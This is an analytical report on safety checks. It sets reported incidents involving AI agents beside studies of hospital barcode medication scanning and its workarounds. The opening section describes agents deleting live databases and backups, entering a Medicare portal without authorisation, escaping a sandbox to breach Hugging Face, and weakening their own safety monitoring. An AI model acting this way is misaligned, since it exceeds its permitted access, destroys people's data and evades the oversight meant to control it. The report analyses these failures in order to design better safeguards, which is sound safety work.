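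PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its database in April 2026. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider, Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* describes several weaknesses that combined to cause the loss. The agent was working on a test version and guessed how Railway's storage behaved instead of checking. Its access token also covered the live version, Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the data.

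Two later accounts are similar but less well documented. *What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026), on a security company's website, retells a developer's Reddit post about an agent that reset a live database because its command pointed there instead of at a safe copy. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was rebuilding a test environment. The environment contained junctions, links that look like folders but lead elsewhere. The agent followed them into the live working files and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* says the agent was allegedly Claude Code. Even less is public about the agent in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. That agent had access to the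 production server.

Other incidents involve intrusion into outside systems. In June 2026, researchers at OpenAI had an agent look up public spending on medicines in Australia. The agent tried several techniques and gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI discovered this in August and emailed a general government mailbox on September 10. By late September, investigators had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information. OpenAI and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disagree about what the agent did, according to *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged access to aggregate statistics and internal file names, while Albanese said the agent had also written files to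 an internal server.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test environment without internet access got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. PBS lists this breach alongside three cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In October, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring.

The table gives the likely class of each error and a check that might have stopped it. "Well-formed" is an inference in every row, since an action that ran must have passed any checks in force, unless it bypassed them. The published accounts mostly omit both the exact call and the checks.

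| Incident | Likely error class | Well-formed? | Check that might have stopped it | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit: deletes a live database during a freeze | Violation or mistake | Yes, it ran | Allowlist of databases that excludes the live one | Whether the agent ignored the freeze or lost track of it |
| DataTalks.Club: deletes the live system and backups | Knowledge-based mistake | Yes, it ran | Allowlist of commands that excludes deletion | Which permissions the agent needed for the move |
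| PocketOS: deletes the live database and backups | Knowledge-based mistake, perhaps also a violation | Yes, Railway accepted it | Allowlist or access token limited to the test version | Whether the agent's explanation is accurate |
| Reddit account: resets a live database | Slip or mistake | Yes, it ran | Allowlist of databases | Whether the agent mixed up two databases or knew of only one |
| Windows junctions: deletes 48,000 files | Knowledge-based mistake | Yes, it ran | Allowlist of folders that follows each link first | The exact command |
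| TV show: deletes the finished edit | Unknown | Probably | Read-only access to the server | The command and its cause |
| Medicare: enters non-public parts of a portal | Violation or mistake | Unclear | Allowlist of the portal's public pages | The requests, and whether the agent wrote files |
| Hugging Face: breaks into an outside platform | Probably a violation | Unclear | Network block that the agents cannot bypass | How many of the calls a schema would have rejected |

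Nothing in these accounts suggests that a better format or type check would have prevented the harm. Allowlists look more promising, but whether they work depends on how they are designed. A list of permitted websites would not have kept the agent out of the Medicare portal, because the portal publishes the kind of statistics the agent was looking for. A list of permitted folders would have accepted the path to a junction, since the link itself was inside the test environment. At Hugging Face, the agents got around an existing restriction. This was a failure of coverage, the share of actions that go through a check.

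In at least four of the eight incidents, the agent performed an ordinary operation on the wrong target. It deleted or reset something that it could have safely deleted or reset in a test copy. Location errors also occur in test runs. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traced 125 failed tasks to reusable instructions for agents, and 24 of those tasks involved output in the wrong place.

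The error classes assigned to these incidents are less certain than the agents' actions. For Replit and PocketOS, the classes rest partly on explanations the agents wrote when users questioned them afterwards. The PocketOS agent listed the safety rules it had broken, which fits a violation, but it also wrote that it had guessed, which fits a mistake. A language model can produce a plausible explanation for either, so these explanations call for the same caution as reasoning traces.

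### Why incident collections overstate the well-formed share

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. A collection of damage cases cannot include calls that software refused, however harmful they would have been.

Suppose the online shop's agent attempts 100 harmful refunds in a year. Sixty are well-formed, such as €49.90 for a stranger's order, and 40 are malformed, such as €4,990 for a kettle. The checks stop 38 of the malformed refunds, but the other two go out through an old part of the software that skips the checks. The shop then has 62 incidents, 60 of them well-formed. An investigator who studies only the incidents finds that 97 percent of the harmful refunds were well-formed, although the share among all harmful attempts was 60 percent.

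More generally, let *w* be the true share of harmful actions that are well-formed. Let *r* be the chance that a malformed harmful action becomes a recorded incident, divided by the same chance for a well-formed one. Then

share among incidents = *w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*) × *r*)

In the shop, *w* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.05. If *w* were only 0.2, 83 percent of incidents would still be well-formed. If the checks stopped every malformed call, *r* would be 0 and any incidents that occurred would be well-formed, whatever the value of *w*. A table in which every classifiable incident is well-formed is therefore compatible with almost any value of *w*.

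Retries also hide some malformed attempts, as they do in counts of critical failures. Publicity adds another bias, since a newspaper may cover the deletion of a company's database but not a refund of €49.90 to the wrong person. Many of the reported deletions came from coding agents, which often work through a command shell, where a check of form has little to test. Incident collections therefore draw heavily on a setting where nearly every harmful action is well-formed, and their results may not apply to agents with narrow tools.

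Harm that nobody notices is more likely to come from a well-formed call than from one that produced an error, so missing these cases lowers the share of recorded incidents that come from well-formed calls. OpenAI took about two months to discover the Medicare breach, and smaller errors may never come to light. However, the missing cases probably lower the share by much less than leaving out refused calls raises it. To measure the true share, an operator would also have to review the refused calls and judge which would have caused harm.

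## Hospital error rates before and after barcode scanning

Researchers have counted the errors that get past barcode scanning and, in separate studies, graded the errors that alerts stopped. Nearly all the studies found fewer errors after scanning began. The reduction in harmful errors is harder to establish because hospitals usually introduced scanners together with other changes.

### A study of 14,041 doses

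In *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010), Poon, Keohane and colleagues studied 35 units of an academic medical centre that was introducing scanners and an electronic medication record as one system. They observed nurses giving 6,723 doses on units without the system and 7,318 on units with it. Two clinicians reviewed the errors and classed those that could harm a patient as potential adverse drug events, whether or not harm followed.

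Errors other than early or late doses fell from 776 (11.5 percent of doses) to 495 (6.8 percent), a relative reduction of 41 percent. Potential adverse drug events from these errors fell by 51 percent, from 3.1 to 1.6 percent of doses. Early and late doses became 27 percent less common, but potential adverse drug events from them did not change significantly.

The researchers also reviewed 3,082 orders for copying errors, which affected 6.1 percent of orders on units without the system and none on units with it. That difference comes from the electronic record rather than the scanning, because the record removes the need to copy orders by hand.

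The Leapfrog Group (2026), an American organisation that rates hospitals on safety, still relies on these results in its fact sheet to show that scanning works. Its *Bibliography* (2026) lists 35 works, and the most recent one that measures the effect of bedside scanning on errors dates from 2018.

### Which harmful errors fell

The 51 percent reduction covers very different kinds of error. The table shows the potentially harmful errors by type. The row for other types gives the totals minus the named types.

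| Type of potentially harmful error | Without scanning (6,723 doses) | With scanning (7,318 doses) | Per 1,000 doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 86 | 18 | 12.8 → 2.5 |
| Dose | 63 | 46 | 9.4 → 6.3 |
| Directions or monitoring | 28 | 32 | 4.2 → 4.4 |
| Wrong medication | 9 | 10 | 1.3 → 1.4 |
| Other types | 27 | 8 | 4.0 → 1.1 |
| Total | 213 | 114 | 31.7 → 15.6 |

Documentation errors account for almost two-thirds of the total reduction. They fell largely because records became electronic, and a hospital could have had most of that benefit without buying a single scanner. Leaving them out gives a better idea of what the comparison of barcodes achieved:

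1. Without scanning, 213 − 86 = 127 potentially harmful errors remain in 6,723 doses, or 1.89 percent.
2. With scanning, 114 − 18 = 96 remain in 7,318 doses, or 1.31 percent.
3. The relative reduction is 1 − 1.31/1.89, or about 31 percent.

Allowing only for chance, counts of this size are consistent with a true reduction of about 10 to 47 percent. The real uncertainty is larger because errors tend to cluster by nurse and by unit.

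Documentation errors arguably belong in the count because they can lead to a patient getting the same dose twice. *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology*, the Pennsylvania advisory, describes a nurse who gave a patient ramipril, a blood pressure drug, in the morning but neither scanned nor recorded it. A second nurse saw that the dose was still due and gave it again. A hospital deciding whether to buy the whole system should therefore use the 51 percent figure, which includes documentation errors. The 31 percent figure is closer to the effect of a check that accepts or rejects an act, though it still includes anything else the new record improved.

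The result for wrong medications is surprising, since a barcode identifies the drug. But with only 9 and 10 cases, the true rate could have more than halved or more than doubled. Some wrong drugs also carry the right barcode. For example, a Pennsylvania pharmacy put a hydrogen peroxide label on a bottle of magnesium citrate, a laxative. Of 128 labelling errors that American hospitals reported to a national database in the summer of 2006, 65 involved a barcode for a different product and 29 involved a barcode for the wrong strength.

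Dose errors fell by about a third but were still the largest group. A package's barcode gives the strength of one tablet, but the nurse decides how many tablets to give. One Pennsylvania nurse correctly scanned a 1 mg tablet of the diuretic Bumex for a patient who needed 0.5 mg, but forgot to break it in half. Errors in directions or monitoring didn't fall. The barcode doesn't contain instructions such as taking the patient's pulse first, so scanning can't detect that a nurse skipped that step.

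### Scanned and unscanned drugs in Rotterdam

Poon and colleagues compared units, so the remaining errors they report cover every observed dose on the units with scanners. In *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning on medication administration errors* (2021), Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues also separated the doses that nurses had scanned from those they had not. Eight trained observers accompanied nurses on six wards of a university hospital in Rotterdam, first in 2018 and 2019 and again in late 2020. Between these two periods, the hospital introduced scanning and a machine that packs single doses into barcoded bags. The nurses did not know the observers were counting errors.

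At least one error occurred in 19.5 percent of 1,490 doses before barcode scanning was introduced and in 15.8 percent of 1,630 doses afterwards. Potentially harmful errors fell much more steeply, from 44 to 5. In the second period, nurses scanned the drug for 911 doses (56 percent). They made errors in 13.0 percent of these, compared with 19.5 percent of the 719 doses without a scan. Some doses had more than one error, so the table contains slightly more errors than doses with errors.

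| Type of error | Scanned drugs (911 doses) | Unscanned drugs (719 doses) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong technique, such as giving a drug too fast | 64 | 35 |
| Wrong handling, such as not shaking a suspension | 32 | 27 |
| Wrong dose | 14 | 21 |
| Drug that nobody had ordered | 6 | 20 |
| Wrong dosage form | 3 | 17 |
| Omission | 3 | 30 |
| All errors | 122 | 150 |
| Potentially harmful errors | 0 | 5 |

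Of the 122 errors with scanned drugs, 96 (79 percent) concerned technique or handling, which the barcode does not encode. The Rotterdam software compared the drug, the strength of each unit and the dosage form with the prescription. It did not check the number of tablets, and nurses complained about this in the accompanying survey. Unordered drugs and wrong dosage forms, which scanning can detect because the barcode identifies the drug and its form, together affected 1.0 percent of scanned doses and 5.1 percent of unscanned ones.

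The software should have displayed an alert for each of those nine errors with scanned drugs, but nurses may have dismissed some alerts. They also scanned the patient's wristband for only 14 percent of doses, so the computer must often have compared the drug with whichever patient's record was open.

The overall difference between 13.0 percent for scanned doses and 19.5 percent for unscanned doses exaggerates the effect of the scan. A nurse has no reason to scan a drug that isn't given, so omitted doses almost always fall in the unscanned group. Without omissions, and assuming that an omitted dose had no other error, the rates are 115 in 908 (12.7 percent) for scanned doses and 110 in 689 (16.0 percent) for unscanned doses, about half the original gap.

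All five potentially harmful errors in the table were in the unscanned group. If scanning made no difference, this would happen by chance only about 2 percent of the time. But the researchers made this comparison after the fact, and nurses had not chosen at random which drugs to scan. Some of the five errors could also be omissions. Even with no potentially harmful errors in 911 scanned doses, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

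### Why the two studies seem to disagree about harm

After scanning began, Poon and colleagues still found 114 potentially harmful errors, or 96 without the documentation errors. Jessurun and colleagues found none among scanned drugs. At the lower of Poon's two rates, 911 doses should have produced about 12 such errors. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

Part of the difference comes from the denominators. Poon's rate covers whole units, including any doses nurses gave without scanning, while the Rotterdam rate of zero covers only scanned doses. Across all 1,630 doses in the second period, the Rotterdam rate is 3 per 1,000, still well below the 13 per 1,000 that Poon's figures give when documentation errors are excluded.

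The two teams also used different thresholds for harm. On the scale Jessurun and colleagues used, category C means that an error reached the patient but did no harm, D that the patient needed monitoring or treatment to make sure it did no harm, and E that it may have caused temporary harm. They counted only errors in category E and above as potentially harmful. Including the 58 category D errors they recorded in the second period would raise the rate on the Rotterdam wards from 3 to 39 per 1,000 doses, which is higher than Poon's rate. The published counts do not divide the 58 between scanned and unscanned drugs, so the zero might not hold at the lower threshold.

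The hospitals had also changed different things. Poon's hospital introduced its electronic record along with the scanners. The Rotterdam hospital already had electronic prescribing and an electronic record, and added scanners and packaged single doses. The packaging may have prevented some errors on its own, since a nurse who receives a bag with one correct tablet has fewer chances to make a mistake. Incompatible infusion combinations also fell, from 21 to 3, and neither the scanners nor the packaging machine, which mostly handles oral medicines, obviously explains this. If some of those combinations were among the 44 harmful errors of the first period, part of the fall in harm had another cause.

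Finally, some drugs are easier to scan than others. *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications*, a study of over 600,000 doses on five wards of a London hospital group, measured how much scanning depended on the form of the medicine. On one ward, the odds that a nurse scanned a drug were 4.5 times as high for tablets as for other forms. The odds for liquids were about a fifth of those for other forms, and on another ward the odds for inhalers were a twenty-fifth. In Rotterdam, the packing machine put barcodes mainly on oral medicines, so the scanned group probably contained more tablets and the unscanned group more infusions and injections, where a small error can do more harm. Scanned drugs may therefore have been safer partly because of their form.

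### Fewer omissions, but not because of the scan

*Effect of bar-code-assisted medication administration on medication administration errors and accuracy* (Helmons, Wargel and Daniels, 2009) reports observations of nurses in a San Diego teaching hospital one month before scanning began and three months after. On two general wards, errors other than timing errors fell from 71 in 888 doses to 24 in 697, which the paper reports as a 58 percent reduction. In two intensive care units, they hardly changed, from 41 in 374 doses to 39 in 394.

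The 58 percent drop came from fewer omitted doses and fewer cases where a drug was not available on the ward. These made up 65 of the 71 errors before scanning and 19 of the 24 after. All other errors, including wrong drugs and wrong doses, went from 6 to 5, which was not a fall as a share of doses.

A scan can't detect an omission, because nobody scans anything. But the new software also displayed a list of the medicines due for each patient. Nurses used to work from a sheet printed once a day, and had to look up later changes and copy them in by hand. The list is a more likely cause of the fall in omissions than the scanner. For the unavailable drugs, Helmons and colleagues suggest that the pharmacy had changed its purchasing and was checking new stock more carefully to make sure the barcodes worked.

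The intensive care units had few errors of the kinds that the system could prevent, with only six omissions before scanning and three after. Low use of the scanners doesn't explain the result there, because nurses scanned 94 percent of doses, compared with 89 percent on the general wards. The samples were small, though, and the researchers had planned them to detect a reduction of about half, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

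On the general wards, the number of doses given at the wrong time rose from 24 to 33, even though nurses gave fewer doses during the observations. Helmons and colleagues did not grade the severity of the errors, so their study can't show whether patients were safer.

### How serious the intercepted errors were

These counts cover only errors that reached patients. *The Cost of Implementing Inpatient Bar Code Medication Administration* (Sakowski and Ketchel, 2013) draws on two earlier studies of six community hospitals in California to find out what the alerts had stopped. Researchers had reviewed the scanners' reports and counted the cases in which a nurse received a valid warning and changed course. This happened in 1.1 percent of attempted doses, ranging from 0.4 to 1.9 percent.

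A panel of pharmacists, nurses and a physician then read anonymous descriptions of the intercepted errors and scored how serious each could have been. They rated 8 percent as moderate, 1 percent as severe and the other 91 percent as minimal at most. Multiplying the two results shows that the alerts stopped about one moderate or severe error per 1,000 doses.

This is much less than the benefit that Poon and colleagues observed, where potentially harmful errors fell by almost 6 per 1,000 doses even excluding documentation errors. Sakowski and Ketchel note that this reduction exceeds any they had considered in their own calculations. Some of the gap may come from different hospitals and standards of harm. But an alert log also leaves out errors that were prevented without an alert, such as when a list of medicines due reminds a nurse to give a dose, or a record of a dose already given prevents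 a second one.

The intercepted errors also seem to have been milder than those that remained. The Californian panel's "moderate" category begins at D on the scale that Jessurun and colleagues used. By that standard, 9 percent of the intercepted errors were potentially harmful, compared with 63 of the 272 errors (23 percent) on the Rotterdam wards after scanning began. The comparison is weak because different people graded the two sets, and because the Californian system also caught timing errors, which are often harmless and which the Rotterdam study left out. But it does not support the idea that a mechanical check removes the dangerous errors first.

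An alert also does not always mean that a nurse made an error. In the London study, 586 alerts in one month led nurses to change what they were doing 216 times, including 93 of the 114 times they had scanned the wrong patient's wristband. Other alerts were false. A nurse who gives two 2.5 mg tablets for a prescribed dose of 5 mg may receive a warning about the wrong medicine, although the medicine and dose are correct. The Californian researchers checked whether warnings were appropriate before counting them, but a hospital that counts every alert as an error prevented will overstate the benefit.

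Scanners are also only one of the ways hospitals stop errors. 24x7's *Barcode medication scanners identified key safeguard ICU near miss events* reports on a study of intensive care errors caught in time at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital. Nurses accounted for 41 percent of the interventions, for instance by following up on irregular orders, and scanners for 31 percent. These figures don't cover errors that nobody caught.

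### Reviews and newer studies

Results differ widely even between similar departments. *Effect of barcode-assisted medication administration on emergency department medication errors* (Bonkowski, Carnes and Melucci, 2013) found 80 percent fewer errors after an urban emergency department introduced scanning. *Barcode medication administration software technology use in the emergency department* (Gauthier-Wetzel, 2022) found a decrease of nearly 11 percent in the emergency department of a US veterans' hospital. Jessurun and colleagues give 30 to 60 percent as the usual range of reduction across all settings.

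Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, summarise four systematic reviews, which suggest that scanning may reduce errors in dose, drug, patient and route but has little effect on timing. They attribute the wide variation in results to how hospitals introduce and use the systems. They also warn against applying American results elsewhere. American hospitals mostly supply medicines in single doses, while British wards keep them in the manufacturers' original packs, and patients may bring in their own medicines with different barcodes.

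Because single-dose packaging matters, Tan, Bingham and Tong (2025) searched five databases for studies of scanning in hospitals that do not use it. They found four. Two gave weak evidence and one gave moderate evidence that scanning reduces some kinds of error, and one gave weak evidence that it increases timing errors. Scanning may still work well in such hospitals, but few researchers have tested it there.

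Older reviews found problems with the studies' methods. Hassink, Jansen and Helmons (2012), in *Effects of bar code-assisted medication administration (BCMA) on frequency, type and severity*, concluded that most studies showed fewer errors, but that studies often did not measure whether nurses used the scanners or whether the benefit lasted. Macquarie University's policy brief *Bar code medication administration systems* (2013) noted that the evidence for fewer errors came from voluntary incident reports, while controlled observational studies had produced inconsistent results. Voluntary reports can fall without any drop in errors if staff report fewer of them.

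Randomised trials would be more reliable. *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions to reduce medication errors* (2025) combined nine trials and found that electronic systems lowered the risk of medication errors by 15 percent, well below the usual 30 to 60 percent. The analysis covered electronic systems in general, and software that advises on treatment did particularly well, so the 15 percent figure can't serve as an estimate for barcode scanning. The result still gives some reason to suspect that studies without random assignment overstate the benefits of such systems.

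In a 2014 survey of 325 American hospitals, 93.7 percent already used barcode scanning, according to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Evidence briefings on interventions to improve medication safety* (2021). So new trials comparing scanning with no scanning would be hard to arrange in the United States.

### What before-and-after comparisons can show

In a before-and-after study, trained observers can count the errors that remain once a check is in use, under nurses' normal working conditions, including broken scanners and busy shifts. Estimating how many errors there would have been without the check is harder, because the earlier period also differs in other ways.

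In Rotterdam, the two rounds of observation were almost two years apart, and the Covid-19 pandemic began in between. Among the nurses who gave details about themselves, the share with more than five years' experience fell from 56 to 33 percent. A less experienced staff might make more errors, which would hide part of the benefit of scanning. The later sample also included more injections, which may help explain why nurses gave drugs too fast more often. The overall reduction in errors was statistically significant only after adjustment for the form of the drug, the time of day and the type of ward.

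Hospitals can also reduce errors without scanners. Helmons and colleagues cite seven Californian hospitals that achieved similar reductions by following their existing procedures more closely and auditing them more often. A hospital that introduces scanning also trains its staff and reviews its procedures, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of scanning from the effects of those changes.

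Introducing scanners in stages helps separate their effect from other changes over time. Thompson, Swanson and colleagues (2018) followed a hospital that gave scanners to four or five units at a time in 11 waves. If errors fall in each group of units when its own scanners arrive, a general trend becomes a less likely explanation. However, the study relied on voluntary reports, which give a less complete count of errors. Staging also can't separate the effect of scanners from that of an electronic record or packaging introduced on the same day.

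Mahmoud and colleagues have designed a study that would fill much of the gap between alert logs and observed errors. They plan to observe about 1,200 doses in each of three British hospital groups and match every alert to what the observer recorded at that moment. A panel will then decide whether each alert responded to a real error. This would show, for the same doses, how many errors the scanner caught, how many it missed and how many alerts were false.

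## Observed workarounds and ignored alerts in barcode scanning

The error rates measured in hospitals depend on how nurses use the scanners as well as on what a barcode can detect. On the Rotterdam wards that Jessurun and colleagues studied, for instance, nurses left many drugs and most wristbands unscanned. Researchers who watched nurses or read system logs have found three ways in which the check loses its effect:

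- **Missing coverage:** the nurse gives the medicine without scanning, so the action never reaches the check.
- **Proxy:** the nurse scans something that stands in for the patient or the package, such as a copy of the wristband taped to a cart.
- **Override:** the computer displays an alert and the nurse goes ahead anyway.

### Workarounds in four Dutch hospitals

A workaround is an informal practice that gets a task done without following the prescribed procedure. In the four Dutch hospitals, van der Veen and colleagues recorded at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 doses, or 62.7 percent. The hospitals had used scanning for two to eight years, so the newness of the system does not explain the workarounds. The table shows the published types of workaround. The last row is the remainder after subtraction, assuming each dose appears under only one type.

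| Type of workaround | Doses | Share of doses with a workaround | Share of all doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural, such as not scanning at all | 1,307 | 36% | 23% |
| Patient scanning, such as a patient without a wristband | 1,017 | 28% | 18% |
| Medicine scanning, such as scanning for several patients at once or ignoring an alert | 400 | 11% | 7% |
| Other | 909 | 25% | 16% |

The 62.7 percent is a rate of workarounds, not of unsafe doses. The observers identified workarounds by comparing their notes with each ward's own procedures, so a hospital with stricter written rules would have more workarounds for the same behaviour. It can also be hard to decide what counts as a workaround. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of earlier research, sometimes had to rely on the reason for a behaviour. For example, it counted an unchecked wristband as a workaround where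 the suggested obstacle was the time needed for the check.

Workload was the factor most strongly linked to workarounds. They occurred in 45 percent of doses on shifts with up to five patients per nurse, and in 85 percent on shifts with six or more. After adjustment for other factors, such as time of day and type of ward, the odds of a workaround were 5.61 times as high on the busier shifts (95 percent confidence interval 2.90 to 10.83). Odds ratios exaggerate differences when an event is common, and here the share of doses with a workaround slightly less than doubled.

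Some of that link may come from differences between the hospitals. The four hospitals averaged four, five, six and seven patients per nurse, and each used different scanning software. If the hospitals with more patients per nurse also had software that was harder to use, the software could have produced much the same figures.

Other results fit the workload explanation only partly. Workarounds affected 94 percent of doses between 6 and 10 p.m., compared with 54 percent in the morning round. They were also more likely on Mondays and Wednesdays than on Sundays, which the researchers attributed to busier weekdays, but the increase was just as large on Saturdays. Nurses with more than two years' experience used workarounds about as often as newer colleagues, which suggests that inexperience was not the main cause.

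### Whether workarounds cause medication errors

Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues analyzed the same observations earlier, in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (2018). They found that the odds of an error were about three times as high for doses with a workaround as for doses without one (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95 percent confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). Chance is unlikely to explain a link this strong, but the link doesn't prove that the workarounds caused the errors.

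One reason is that 78 percent of the errors were omissions, which leave the nurse nothing to scan. If the observers counted some of these doses as unscanned, the omission caused the workaround instead of resulting from it. A scan might catch an unordered drug or a wrong dose, but these made up only 8 percent and 6 percent of the errors.

Another reason is that a busy shift can cause both workarounds and errors. Suppose workarounds had no effect on errors, and nurses made errors with 2 percent of doses when they had up to five patients and 10 percent when they had more. Applied to the Dutch counts, these invented rates give errors in 6.9 percent of doses with a workaround and 3.5 percent of the others, an odds ratio of about 2. Statistical adjustment can remove this effect only for factors the researchers measured. They did not measure everything that might make a nurse both skip a scan and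 make a mistake, such as a confused patient or a drug missing from the cart.

Still, workarounds probably do some harm, since skipping the scan removes whatever protection it offers. The study doesn't establish how much of the threefold difference comes from that loss. A trial that reduced workarounds on some wards but not others could measure it.

### Causes in the design of the check

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006 for *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008). They shadowed and interviewed nurses, attended staff meetings, took part in a formal analysis of what could go wrong, and read a month of logs. They identified 15 kinds of workaround. In seven, the nurse or doctor leaves out a step, and in another seven, the nurse changes a step or adds an unauthorised one. The last is recording a dose before the patient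 has taken it.

The researchers traced these practices to 31 probable causes: 12 in the organisation, 11 in the technology, 3 in the task, 3 in the surroundings and 2 in the patient. Many were defects in the equipment or in the way the hospital had set it up:

- Some computer carts did not fit into patients' rooms, so they stayed in the corridor.
- Scanners beeped for a successful scan and for a wrong one.
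- The pharmacy sent two 20 mg tablets when the system would accept only the barcode of a 40 mg tablet.
- Labels reminding nurses to scan the barcode covered the barcode.

A single cause often led to several workarounds, and 14 of the 15 workarounds arose partly because the standard procedure was slow or difficult. Koppel and colleagues found no malicious workarounds. Some were deliberate trade-offs, such as giving an urgent medicine without scanning it first to save time. They conclude that more rules may not help, and that following the policy should nearly always be easier than working around it. They identified the workarounds and their causes, but did not rank the workarounds by the errors they cause.

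Later research has found similar results. Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, reviewed 11 qualitative studies from six countries. Training, leadership and similar factors could help or hinder scanning, depending on how the hospital handled them. Three factors appeared only as barriers: materials such as barcodes and wristbands, the design of the system, and the work environment. The review is only partly independent of the study by Koppel and colleagues, which is one of the 11, and it did not assess the quality of the evidence.

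### Medicines that nobody scans

At a 700-bed Norwegian hospital, observers watched 44 nurses give 884 medicines to 213 patients. The nurses scanned 71 percent of all medicines and 91 percent of those that could be scanned. About 22 percent of the medicines must therefore have had no usable barcode, and nurses skipped the scan for another 7 percent. The 91 percent may overstate normal scanning, because some nurses said they were using the scanner only when someone was watching.

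In *Understanding the facilitators and barriers to barcode medication administration by nursing staff*, Grailey, Hussain and colleagues (2023) found that nurses at a London hospital trust had not scanned 68.7 percent of 164,810 scannable doses in five weeks. All 27 nurses interviewed described scanning as good for patient safety, so persuading nurses that the check is worthwhile would do little on such wards. They complained of awkward trolleys, lost time, broken equipment and short staffing.

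Coverage also changes over time. *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications*, the 2025 study of another London trust, followed five wards for 16 months after scanning began. Over the whole period, the share of medicines scanned ranged from 5.6 percent on a busy acute ward to 67 percent on a ward for mostly planned admissions. On the acute ward, the share fell from around 25 percent at the start to around 5 percent. An evaluation in the first month would have been a poor guide to how the check worked a year later.

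By contrast, one ward's scanning rate rose from under 20 percent to over 55 percent. A senior nurse there led a campaign that recognised the colleagues who scanned most, and nurses in charge also discussed practical problems with the staff and tried to fix them. The competition may not have caused the increase, since comparing nurses' scanning performance was a barrier in the studies that Kuitunen and colleagues reviewed.

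High rates of identity checking are possible in British hospitals. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* (Barakat and Franklin, 2020) compared two similar surgical wards. Nurses checked the identity of all patients on the ward with scanners and 74 percent of patients on the ward without them. Drug rounds took about as long on both wards. Two wards are too few to show that scanning caused the difference in identity checks, but they do show that scanning doesn't have to slow nurses down.

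The logs may not show why nurses skip scans. On four of the five London wards, the most common reason recorded for not scanning a medicine was "barcode unreadable", which was also the first option on the menu. Observers elsewhere in the trust saw nurses dismiss the prompt without trying to scan. Some barcodes were unreadable, but a hospital that replaced every label because of its log might prevent fewer skipped scans than it expected.

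### Scans of a copy

A patient's wristband may be hard to scan because it is wet, chewed or under a blanket, or because the patient is asleep. Koppel and colleagues found extra copies of wristband barcodes on carts, door frames, clipboards and the scanners themselves. Some nurses carried copies on belt rings or wore several on a sleeve. The computer accepts a copy because it contains the same number as the original, but the copy isn't attached to the patient. A nurse at the wrong bedside can therefore scan the right patient's copy and receive confirmation that everything matches.

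A nurse who needs four tablets may scan one package four times instead of scanning all four, assuming the other three are identical. If one of them contains a different strength, the computer can't detect it. A nurse may also remove the tablets first and scan the empty packages together, which leaves unlabelled tablets on the cart.

According to Lichtner and Dowding, in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration*, scanning can prevent an error only if the nurse completes the checks for one patient at a time and before giving the medicine. A scan after the patient has swallowed the tablet can at best reveal the mistake.

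Proxies are harder to find than missing scans because a scanned copy looks like perfect compliance in the record, where an unscanned dose would leave a gap. Someone has to look for the copies in person. A hospital that sets a target for scanning rates could encourage copies, because they count towards the target.

### Overridden alerts

The alerts that changed what nurses did in the London study were 37 percent of the total, leaving out the acute ward, where scanning was too rare. The response depended heavily on the type of alert:

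| Alert | Number | Changed the nurse's action |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient's wristband | 114 | 82% |
| Wrong patient's order | 13 | 46% |
| Discontinued or expired order | 117 | 27% |
| All other types, by subtraction | 342 | 25% |

Nurses seem to have taken an alert seriously when it was usually right and easy to act on. If they had been dismissing alerts out of habit, the shares should have been more alike. An override also isn't always an error. A nurse who can't scan a damaged wristband may confirm the patient's identity another way, and the log records an override. Nurses therefore made a sensible decision in an unknown number of the 63 percent of alerts that changed nothing.

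False alerts also affect how people respond to later warnings. Kuitunen and colleagues list outdated, irrelevant and unclear alerts among the causes of alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings because so many are useless. Some correct alerts never reach the nurse. Koppel and colleagues describe alarms that staff had muted to avoid disturbing patients, and warnings on a computer in the corridor while the nurse was at the bedside. A log may record these missed alerts as overrides, although nobody decided to ignore them.

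The word "override" can also cover doses that nobody scanned. In the month of American logs, nurses recorded 10.3 percent of about 308,000 doses without a confirming scan, and Koppel and colleagues count all of these as overrides. For 24,620 of these 31,772 doses, the only stated reason was that the barcode would not scan. If the stated reasons are right, the check could not run on most of these doses, and better alerts would not have helped.

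### How the losses combine

The three losses multiply. For an error that the scanner can detect,

chance of stopping it = coverage × share of scans that are genuine × share of correct alerts that the nurse heeds

Take 100 cases in which a nurse is about to give a medicine to the wrong patient. Suppose that nurses scan in 70 percent of cases, that 90 percent of the scans are of the wristband on the patient, and that nurses heed 82 percent of the alerts, as they did in London for wrong wristbands:

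1. In 30 cases, the nurse does not scan, and the error goes through.
2. In 7 of the other 70, the nurse scans a copy that matches the prescription, so no alert appears.
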